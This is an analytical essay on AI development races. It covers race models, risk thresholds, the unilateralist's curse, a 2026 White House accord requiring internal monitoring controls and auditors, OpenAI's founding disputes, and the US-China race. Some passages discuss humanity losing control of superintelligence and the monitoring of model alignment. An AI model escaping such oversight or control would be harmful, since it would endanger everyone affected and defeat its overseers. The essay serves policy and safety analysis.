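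The risk has two causes, the contest for the prize and each lab's disregard for part of the danger it creates, and the share due to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. If speed no longer affects who wins, the risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the way to the common rule's figure. If each lab is first made to count all the danger its own research creates, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total improvement. The contest's share averages 65 percent over the two orders. The causes reinforce each other, since a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates is more willing to take risks to win the prize.

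A larger prize also raises the risk. In the main scenario, the winner takes half of the industry's final value as a prize and all the labs share the other half equally, so the winner ends up with four times as much as a loser, and the risk is 75 percent. If the prize is only a quarter of the total, the winner ends up with twice as much as a loser, and the risk falls to about 49 percent. If the prize is three quarters, the risk rises to 81 percent. Armstrong's model involves a different kind of choice, but a more equal division makes the race safer in both models.

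More labs also make the race worse, partly because each has more rivals to take the prize from. The table assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own fixed amount of danger, individual labs may slow down as others join. But total risk still rose in the cases Gan calculated, which had up to five labs. Having only a few developers is also dangerous, because of who would then hold the power.

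### What the numbers can and can't support

The inputs are scenario values, not estimates of how dangerous AI is. The 75 percent risk, the 18 months and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The contest's large role is therefore partly a result of this assumption.

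If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. The contest accounts for 69 percent of the difference if it is removed first, 20 percent if it is removed second, and 44 percent on average. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to make labs race at least as fast as assumed, even without the contest. Someone who accepts the 5 percent median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers would therefore have less reason to blame the prize for the labs' speed. The people most drawn to the mootness claim usually have much higher estimates, and the contest matters most at those estimates.

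The model also assumes that the danger ends when the labs finish the race, perhaps because an AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. If the danger continues after that, a common rule might only postpone some of the risk.

### One careful lab, or complete openness

If one of the three labs slowed to the common rule's pace on its own, the other two would cut their capability research from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the risk would fall from 75 to 57 percent. This drop is only 27 percent of what it would be if the rule bound all three. A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't last, because each would gain by speeding up again. If the prize were smaller relative to what each lab keeps anyway, rivals might even respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

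Complete openness would work much better. If every lab published its capability research immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each lab's work would advance and endanger all of them equally. Gan finds that labs would then choose the same pace a common rule would set, even without the rule. In practice, publication would fall short of this because labs would delay some releases and keep other work private, and foreign rivals could read what they published.

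This result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that information makes races more dangerous because the two models define openness differently. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how capable their rivals are and can still beat them by cutting corners, whereas in Gan's, teams receive their rivals' discoveries and all finish at the same time whatever they do. Partial openness could therefore be worse than either secrecy or full publication. If labs copied one another's ideas but still raced to finish their own systems, the leader's margin would shrink, and in Armstrong's model this would lower the leader's safety level.

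### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, who quotes the text, each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that makes sure the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

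Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the company's pledge, under the accord it signed, to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". It also announces that a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI, has begun to receive access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments, which goes further than the accord requires. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess, and so implicitly accepts that who gains from AI can affect judgements about its safety.

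The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. The text leaves legislation for later, saying "it may make sense to codify these steps". Duball calls the arrangement self-regulatory in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Basu (2026) summarizes the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

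Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies later agreed to deadlines. They are to form their safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are also to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

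None of this limits speed, so in Gan's model each lab still gains as much from a month's lead as before, and the race goes on at the same pace. The audits might still help by making labs put more effort into safety. Suppose they raised every lab's safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power. The labs would use all the rest for capability, and the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. Under a common rule, the same safety effort would bring the risk down to 4.1 percent.

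Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If it became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept to their old pace, the risk would fall to 63 percent. But the labs would speed up, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent. Across the larger improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit.

A reduction of 21 points would still be worth having, so the model gives no reason to think the audits are useless. It also isn't meant to represent how monitoring works in practice. A damning report might persuade a board to delay an AI model, which would slow at least one lab. But that board would have to accept the delay while its rivals carried on, because the accord doesn't make them wait. Even if the four commitments became law, each company could still choose its own speed.

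### If no precaution works

In the race models, developers know how to make AI safer but skimp on precautions because they are slow or expensive. MIRI's researchers make the good point that if nobody knows how, sharing the prize will reduce conflict between developers but won't prevent the failure.

To put this into Armstrong's model, suppose that total precautions give only a 5 percent chance of success instead of certainty, and that smaller precautions give proportionately less. Every payoff shrinks by the same factor, so the teams make the same choices as before. In the two-team example, the risk is now about 99 percent with no pledge, 97 percent if the winner gives away four fifths of the prize, and 95 percent if it gives away everything. The four-fifths pledge now reduces the risk by about two percentage points, down from 43.

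Gan's model leads to a similar result. If labs learn nothing from safety research, delay only prolongs their exposure to danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would choose to slow down. Whether a slower race is safer depends on whether people can use the extra time to learn how to control AI, and Gan bases the model's assumption about this on the forecasters' scenario.

If MIRI is right about the engineering, sharing the gains does little to make the AI itself safer, and the only thing that helps much is not building it. Neither model includes this option. Some team always finishes in Armstrong's model, while in Gan's the labs' payoff shrinks towards zero the longer they take to finish, however safe the world remains in the meantime.

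If every developer agreed with MIRI, stopping might be fairly easy. Hardly anyone would want to win a race that gave the winner a 5 percent chance of survival, provided life without superintelligence was tolerable. Gan describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms face a shared risk of disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back together. But developers disagree about the risk. Someone who thinks it is 5 percent will want to continue when someone who thinks it is 95 percent wants everyone to stop, and one of them has to be able to overrule the other.

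Who can order a stop to AI development is a question of control. A single careful company can't do it if its rivals would only slow down slightly. MIRI's off switch would give that power to governments, whereas the accord leaves it with the companies.

How the gains are divided also affects whether labs would comply with a halt to development, even if it can't make superintelligence safe. Under any limit on development, a lab that believes it could control superintelligence can improve its chance of winning by working in secret, and a larger prize makes that more tempting. If the lab would have to share most of the prize anyway, it has less reason to cheat, and inspectors have an easier job.

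## Why those who stand to gain may accept more risk

A developer with no rivals would still have to decide whether the possible gains from a powerful AI were worth the chance of disaster. People who expect different gains can reasonably decide differently, even if they agree about the size of the risk and would all die in a disaster.

Give a person's life as it is now a value of 1, and death a value of 0. Suppose a successful AI would raise the value of that life to 1 + g, and the project has a probability p of killing everyone. The gamble is then worth (1 − p)(1 + g) to this person, and refusing it is worth 1. Gambling is the better choice whenever

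p < g/(1 + g)

An investor who expects success to triple the value of their life (g = 2) should accept any risk up to 67 percent. A clerk who expects life to get 10 percent better (g = 0.1) should stop at 9 percent, and someone who would gain nothing (g = 0) should accept no risk. If the risk is 30 percent, the investor wants to go ahead and the clerk doesn't, and neither has made a mistake. But if the investor runs the company, the clerk faces the 30 percent risk anyway.

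The formula assumes that people care only about their own lives. If the person deciding also values everyone else's survival at w, on the same scale, they lose 1 + w in a disaster, and the highest risk they should accept falls to g/(1 + g + w). With g = 2 and w = 3, that is 33 percent instead of 67. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. One reason is that a selfish person can't wait a century for safer methods, as humanity can. Binder also warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of extinction, presumably because they can lower a project's risk enough that someone who would otherwise have held back goes ahead.

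### How much growth is worth dying for

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones uses standard economic models to examine how much risk faster growth could justify. In the simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, each year of using it carries a 1 percent chance of ending humanity, and society decides how long to use it. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, and staying alive becomes more valuable to them. An average American already values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption, or roughly $250,000 against $40,000. The best time to stop using AI is when that multiple reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

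How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, which makes everyone 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and society should stop after four and a half years, when everyone is 57 percent richer and the AI has carried a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the growth rate divided by the risk is only 5. The value of life is already above that, so society shouldn't start at either value of γ.

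In Jones's second model, society makes one decision and faces the whole risk at once. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With it, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or jumps immediately to infinity, and the death rate either stays the same or halves, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that society should accept:

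| Value of γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people soon approach the ceiling. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. They don't run into the ceiling in the same way, because a person is risking years of life to gain more years of life. In another example, everyone lives twice as long and nobody discounts the future. This doubles the world's value, so a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing would accept a risk of up to 50 percent. The simple formula gives the same answer for g = 1.

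Jones notes that these models treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and for them the cutoffs should be lower. The models also give everyone the same consumption, so they can't show what happens when the person deciding gains more than everyone else.

### The very rich and the rest

Money alone can't explain why a billionaire would accept more risk from AI. Jones points out that poor people have more reason than rich people to risk their lives for higher living standards. We can roughly estimate the difference with his utility function. At γ = 2, the wellbeing of someone who consumes c times the American average is 7 − 1/c, which can't exceed 7. If AI offered infinite consumption but no extra years of life, the highest risk worth accepting would be 1/(7c), ignoring any growth that would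 have happened anyway. Someone who consumes $10,000 a year should accept a risk of up to 57 percent, someone at the average of $40,000 up to 14 percent, and someone who consumes $4 million up to about 0.14 percent.

By this reasoning, the founders of AI companies should be among the most cautious people. If they aren't, they must either think the risk is very low or want something besides consumption. A founder who can already buy anything may still badly want to be the person who built superintelligence, or to have a say in what it does. Company shares could matter more to a young engineer with a mortgage than to the founder, so some employees may have stronger financial reasons to accept the risk than founders do.

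Sharing the gains widely can also make the public more willing to take risks. At a 30 percent risk, the clerk with g = 0.1 objects. If the company promises a payment that raises the clerk's g to 0.5, the highest risk the clerk will accept rises to 33 percent and the clerk stops objecting, although the AI is no safer. Sharing the prize made developers more careful in the race models, but here it could remove political opposition that would have stopped them. The clerk at least gets something in return for the risk, but anyone who cares about future generations has reason to worry if companies can win public support this way.

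### Who gains from haste

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) makes the strongest case for taking large risks, based on the interests of ordinary people. He considers only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately is then better than never launching it if the risk of killing everyone is below 97 percent. In the simple formula, a life 35 times as long gives g = 34, and 34/35 is 97 percent. If the cure added only 20 years, the same calculation would give a threshold of 33 percent.

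Few people would have to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Someone who waits avoids some of the risk from AI but may die of something else first. In his basic model, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, m₁ is the chance afterwards, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a fifth each year. People with different life expectancies should then want different launch dates:

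| Years of life left, on average | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 years | 31% |
| 40 | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 60 | 9.0 years | 7% |

Old and sick people therefore have a reason to want advanced AI sooner. So do people who are poor or miserable, since they have less to lose and might gain a much better life. Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should launch advanced AI sooner than one that counts everyone equally. On these grounds alone, a healthy, wealthy executive should prefer to wait longer than a dying patient would, which complicates the view that a reckless elite is imposing risk on a cautious public.

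However, the argument assumes that the dying patient would get the medicine. If treatment went only to people who could pay, a poor patient's g might be close to zero, leaving no reason to accept any risk. Bostrom acknowledges that developers might gain disproportionate profits and glory, and that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he leaves these matters outside the paper. His case for haste on behalf of the poor needs to address them, because its strength depends on how much access the poor would have to what AI produces.

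The result also depends on ignoring most of what people care about besides their own lives. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a reader objected that people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. The post's defender agreed, but added that concern for ageing parents favours accepting more risk. If someone values the world's survival at 100 times their own present life, the 97 percent cutoff falls to 25 percent. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

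Bostrom's practical advice is less extreme than the 97 percent figure. He suggests that developers move quickly until they can build the system, then perhaps pause for months or a few years, when safety researchers can learn the most, before deploying it fully. Someone has to be able to order that pause. A developer with a long lead could do so alone, but Bostrom thinks current leads are only a few months.

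### Good intentions and honest errors

The number of developers who could go ahead without anyone else's agreement would matter even if none of them stood to gain. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Any one of them can carry out a project that affects the whole group, and each makes an honest but fallible judgement about whether it would do good. If the project is harmful, the person who most overestimates its value is the one who carries it out. For example, many landowners could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin did so because he thought a few would do little harm, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

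If each of N people has an independent probability q of wrongly judging a harmful project safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

With five developers and q = 10 percent, that is 41 percent. A different rule about who may proceed gives a very different result, even with the same five people. The table assumes that each also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe project dangerous:

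| Rule | Chance of launching a dangerous project | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five may go ahead | 41% | 0.001% |
| One chosen member decides | 10% | 10% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring everyone's agreement creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic person can then block a good project. Bostrom and colleagues give UN Security Council vetoes as a possible example. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), a working-paper version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, shows that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias towards action. They prefer deferring to laws and other institutions that already discourage people from acting alone.

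These percentages depend on developers making independent errors. AI companies hire from the same universities, read the same papers and use similar tests, so they could all miss the same flaw. If their errors were perfectly correlated, every rule in the table would have a 10 percent chance of launching a dangerous project. A majority vote among companies is therefore probably less safe than the table suggests. An outside body that runs its own tests could be more useful than a sixth company with a vote.

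*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that the curse doesn't affect everyone who can act alone, because a rational person allows for it. Someone who finds that four equally careful colleagues have decided against a project should wonder what they know. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point and calculate how much more cautious each person should become as the group grows. But a developer who hopes to become rich or famous may be slow to conclude that the others are right. The two causes of risk can also combine. A developer willing to accept a 25 percent risk would only have to underestimate the danger slightly to go ahead with a project whose true risk is 30 percent, while one who would accept 9 percent would have to underestimate it by a lot. If a greater appetite for risk raised q from 10 to 20 percent, the chance that at least one of five went ahead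 would rise from 41 to 67 percent.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted without society's consent have often done good, and points out that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. This is a fair reason not to require permission for most inventions, but a weaker one for a project that might kill everyone, because the historical record can't include a project that did.

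### Are developers mistaken or selfish?

The Effective Altruism Forum post that predicts the head of OpenAI will die like everyone else concludes that developers who bring catastrophe closer are acting against their own interests. On this view, they must be confused, and other people should explain their mistake to them instead of trying to defeat them. The author accepts that getting a hearing from the heads of AI companies may depend on money and politics, but expects their interests to coincide with the public's once they understand the danger.

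This is nearly right if catastrophe is nearly certain. At a 99 percent risk, only someone whose life would become more than 100 times as valuable should gamble. At 95 percent, it would have to become more than 20 times as valuable. That rules out nearly everyone, but not a selfish person who expected to live for 1,400 years. At 30 percent, developers and the public can agree on all the facts and still want different things. The post avoids this disagreement by assuming that everyone would enjoy much the same utopia, so g would be about equal for everyone. Someone who doubts that assumption has no reason to expect a conflict of interests to disappear once everyone understands the risk.

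Some insiders evidently understand the risk. Evan Hubinger works at Anthropic despite his own estimate of the chance of extinction. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) quotes Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2015 that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He may have been partly joking.

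People can have unselfish reasons to stay at an AI company. An engineer might think that the risk is 30 percent if careful people leave the industry and 25 percent if they stay. Staying would then be right even for someone with nothing to gain. But people at every company can tell themselves this, and those with valuable shares have a financial reason to believe it. Mistakes are hard to separate from motives here because an interest in going ahead can affect what a person honestly believes about the danger.

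Explaining the risk to developers is worthwhile in either case, but the unilateralist's curse limits what it can achieve. Suppose five developers err independently, and explanation halves each one's chance of misjudging a dangerous project, from 10 to 5 percent. If any of them could go ahead alone, there would still be a 23 percent chance that at least one did. Requiring a majority to agree would bring the chance of the project going ahead below 1 percent, even if each developer's chance of error stayed at 10 percent.

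### Risk without consent

Critics who focus on consent object to developers' conduct whether or not the developers mean well. The philosopher Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of talking about respect for democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent, a charge similar to one in Current Affairs. Altman once expressed the same feeling, saying that if he weren't involved he would ask, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" (quoted in Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*).

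The philosophical version of the complaint draws on contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Torres explains that, on this view, extinction isn't wrong in itself and would be acceptable if everyone freely chose not to have children. But an AI that killed everyone would harm people who had never agreed to die. A person with g = 0 could reasonably reject a principle that let companies impose a large risk of death on everyone to benefit a few. Torres doubts that AI is likely to kill everyone, so this objection doesn't depend on a high estimate of the danger.

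The problem of consent also applies to Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery for a fatal disease. A surgeon who thinks an operation would help still has to ask the patient. A developer of superintelligence would impose the risk on eight billion people at once, including some who would refuse it but couldn't opt out, and a good average result wouldn't make up for overriding their refusal.

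One reply, based on Bostrom's figures, is that about 170,000 people die every day, and a ban on superintelligence would deny some of them a chance they might want to take. If everyone had to consent before a launch, one healthy person could overrule millions of dying patients. Both groups have to live with the same outcome, so consent here has to mean a fair collective decision, such as a vote or a decision by accountable governments. The decision might still be to gamble, but no company would make it on everyone else's behalf.

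Polls suggest that American voters want more say over AI than they have. Demand Progress' *Instead of Listening to Americans* reports that 79 percent want AI companies to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them, and 57 percent want more government oversight even if it slows progress. A December 2025 poll of 2,257 likely voters for Demand Progress, reported by Common Dreams, found that 18 percent of Republicans, 9 percent of independents and 8 percent of Democrats trusted companies to give safety enough priority. Demand Progress campaigns for regulation, so its choice of questions may have pushed answers in that direction, but other polling also shows support for regulation. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that almost three quarters of respondents backed strong regulation and only 5 percent favoured unregulated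 development.

These answers don't measure what probability of catastrophe people would accept. A voter who wants proof of safety might refuse any risk, or might accept a 5 percent risk from a government agency and none from a company. The 57 percent who would put up with slower progress may also expect to gain little from faster progress. If so, a larger share of the benefits could change their minds. And the polls covered only Americans, who are rich by world standards. If Jones and Bostrom are right about poverty and illness, a poor or dying person elsewhere might accept a much larger risk, provided they would share in the benefits.

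## When worry about who controls AI makes the danger worse

Carlsmith calls asking whose values AI will serve "race-spurring", which suggests a more practical defence of the mootness claim than his retort about the poisoned banana. Developers who keep hearing how terrible it would be for a rival to win may hurry.

A company or government might look at whoever is ahead in AI, imagine what they would do with superintelligence, and decide that the surest way to prevent it is to get there first. So it raises money, hires people and builds faster. The leader now has a challenger that openly distrusts it, and has the same reason to speed up. This can happen without greed on either side, and both may sincerely want a good future for everyone and believe that AI could kill everyone.

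An example with invented numbers shows how fear of a rival can outweigh fear of disaster. Developer B is working alone and carefully, with a 20 percent risk of disaster. If developer A joins the race, both hurry, the risk rises to 50 percent, and each is equally likely to win. As in Armstrong's race model, B's success is worth 1 − e to A, where e is A's enmity towards B. Staying out is worth 0.8 × (1 − e) to A, and joining is worth 0.5 × (1 − e/2).

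| A's enmity towards B | Value to A of staying out | Value to A of joining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

A should stay out if its enmity, e, is below about 0.55 and join if it is higher. Anyone who persuades A to raise e from 0.4 to 0.8 therefore cuts everyone's chance of survival from 80 percent to 50. That is a good reason to raise the subject of control carefully. But it is an awkward argument for dismissing the subject, because it depends on people's beliefs about control changing the risk of catastrophe.

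### How fear of Google helped to create OpenAI

Emails made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, some by OpenAI itself, show how the company's founders reasoned. On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought "almost definitely not", and in that case it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. Musk gave a similar account in court in April 2026, saying that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time, and that "There was no counterbalance" (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

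OpenAI's founders meant to share what they built. Altman suggested that a board of five, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use the technology when it wasn't obvious what would be good for the world. The researchers' financial rewards wouldn't depend on what they built. Greg Brockman, another founder, wanted OpenAI to be a neutral group that would get people talking about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company".

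OpenAI's founders were competing with DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, from the first day. On the morning of the public announcement in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a huge counter-offer, and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He told Brockman to do whatever it took to hire the best people.

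By 2017 OpenAI's founders thought they needed far more money than donors would give, and discussed setting up a for-profit company. Musk wanted most of the shares and initial control. On 20 September, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, warned him in a letter that this gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.) ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* also quotes the letter. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an AI dictatorship, so it made no sense to them to design a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. He left the board in February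 2018 and later started a competing company, xAI.

Shortly before Musk left OpenAI, he told his co-founders that it was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied with an almost pure version of the mootness claim: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." He wanted OpenAI to reverse the Cold War slogan "better dead than red" and make clear that it would not destroy the world in a close race. In the same email, he set out plans to develop custom AI chips, build a massive data centre and grow the staff from about 40 at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020.

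Brockman probably saw no contradiction, since he also thought OpenAI was unusually well placed to solve safety. But his email is evidence that people may keep racing even when they fully accept that a catastrophe would make the winner irrelevant, because they can conclude that the world will be safer if they are ahead.

It's harder to say how much OpenAI added to the danger, because Google was already spending heavily on AI and someone else might have challenged it anyway. But the emails show that fear of a single controller made the founders compete harder for researchers, computing power and money, as the race-spurring argument predicts.

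### What the trial settled

The trial in Oakland, California, did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding promises. In May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to DW. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Because of the time limit, jurors did not rule on whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its charitable trust, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains, or on OpenAI's defence that Musk had tried to hire away its employees for a rival business.

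Altman testified that OpenAI began partly because "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person" (Fortune, 2026). He described a "hair-raising" moment when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, and Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. Altman also said that Musk had first asked for 90 percent of the equity and always wanted a majority, according to Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial*.

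As a defendant, Altman had a strong incentive to make Musk look power-hungry. Musk's own email of September 2017 is more mixed. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly, and he imagined a board of about 16 on which he would have a quarter of the influence. The co-founders had good evidence that he wanted control at the start, but nobody can know whether he would have given it up.

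Musk helped to found OpenAI because he didn't want to leave humanity's future to Google. In his later court case, his lawyers called the computer scientist Stuart Russell as an expert witness. According to SecurityWeek, Russell testified that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept the dangers of AI out of the case as far as she could, but when Musk's lawyer said that everyone could die, she called it ironic that Musk was building an AI company. TechRadar quotes her as adding that some people don't want to put humanity's future in Musk's hands.

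### The United States and China

The founders were also thinking about China. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news article about Beijing's plans for AI and commented that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed, and sketched a path from nonprofit to for-profit company to government project.

In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race with China would expose the United States to three dangers: it might lose the race, it might provoke a war (possibly a nuclear one), or humanity might lose control of superintelligence, in which case neither country would win.

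The risk of war comes partly from how hard AI is to measure. Intelligence agencies can count a rival's missiles more easily than they can tell how capable its AI is or how fast it is improving. Either side might therefore overestimate its chances in a war, or fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, and attack the other's data centres first. Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that this would happen, since officials tend to regard superintelligence as science fiction and both countries have nuclear weapons. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. Racing would also leave less time for alignment research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it.

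It isn't clear that the United States and China have started racing to build superintelligence. China isn't obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as though it were trying to get there first, and neither country has imposed the secrecy and controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. The United States has even relaxed its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race, concludes that the story of a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". If American leaders keep repeating that story, China may feel that it has to race.

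A government's public behaviour is weak evidence of what it might be doing in secret, so an American official could reasonably want to prepare in case this picture is wrong. But the official should also ask who benefits from the warnings. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, and Rendall and colleagues compare it with past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. In this case, asking who gains from AI could help to prevent a race.

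Fear of misaligned AI can also be a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely because a healthy lead would let it slow down at the critical moment, spend more effort on alignment, and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. The argument has some merit, since a leader with a large enough margin in Armstrong's race model can take every precaution. But two rival countries can't both have a large lead, and if both try to get one, they may only go faster.

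Rendall and colleagues also object that the plan assumes China won't attack before the United States finishes, and that China will then accept American terms or the United States can disarm it without intolerable losses. They add that an American monopoly might put a dictator in power at home. The plan also requires a government that wants to use its lead to improve safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

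Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang worry that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind a rival. That reasoning echoes the old slogan "better dead than red", which Brockman had hoped OpenAI would reverse.

### An AI that serves everyone

One way to make a rival's victory less frightening is to build an AI that doesn't serve whoever built it. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a superintelligence that acts on humanity's volition. A person's volition is roughly what they would choose if they understood the situation better. If Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, giving him box A doesn't really help him. The AI would work out what people would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up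 further together. It would act where those wishes agree.

A strong, settled preference held by 10 percent of people might counter a weak, confused one held by 60 percent, so agreement in this sense isn't a majority vote. In Yudkowsky's first version, the AI would need more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to keep it away from one. If people's wishes were too chaotic to work out, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. He soon came to see the proposal only as a starting procedure, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace with something else entirely.

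One of Yudkowsky's stated aims was to avoid "creating a motive for modern-day humans to fight over the initial dynamic", the procedure the AI starts with. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. Other people can advise the programmers about Dennis, but Yudkowsky crosses the adviser's own name out of any advice before reading it. Few people would then recommend giving the world to Dennis, or to any other individual.

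He applies the same test to an unlikely team of al-Qaeda programmers skilled enough to align an AI and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They ask what they would tell an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't do it. The best advice he might accept is to include the whole world in the extrapolation. They should then follow that advice themselves. Developers in the United States and China could reason the same way.

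The essay also contains an early version of the mootness claim. Yudkowsky writes that without a technical solution, it doesn't matter what the designer of a superintelligence wants, and that arguing about its goals is like planning the victory party before winning the battle. He thought careless academics were more likely than terrorists to build a disastrous AI first, and that talk of terrorists gave people an excuse to go back to arguing about politics. He wrote the essay anyway, because a project can solve every technical problem and still fail by giving the AI a bad task.

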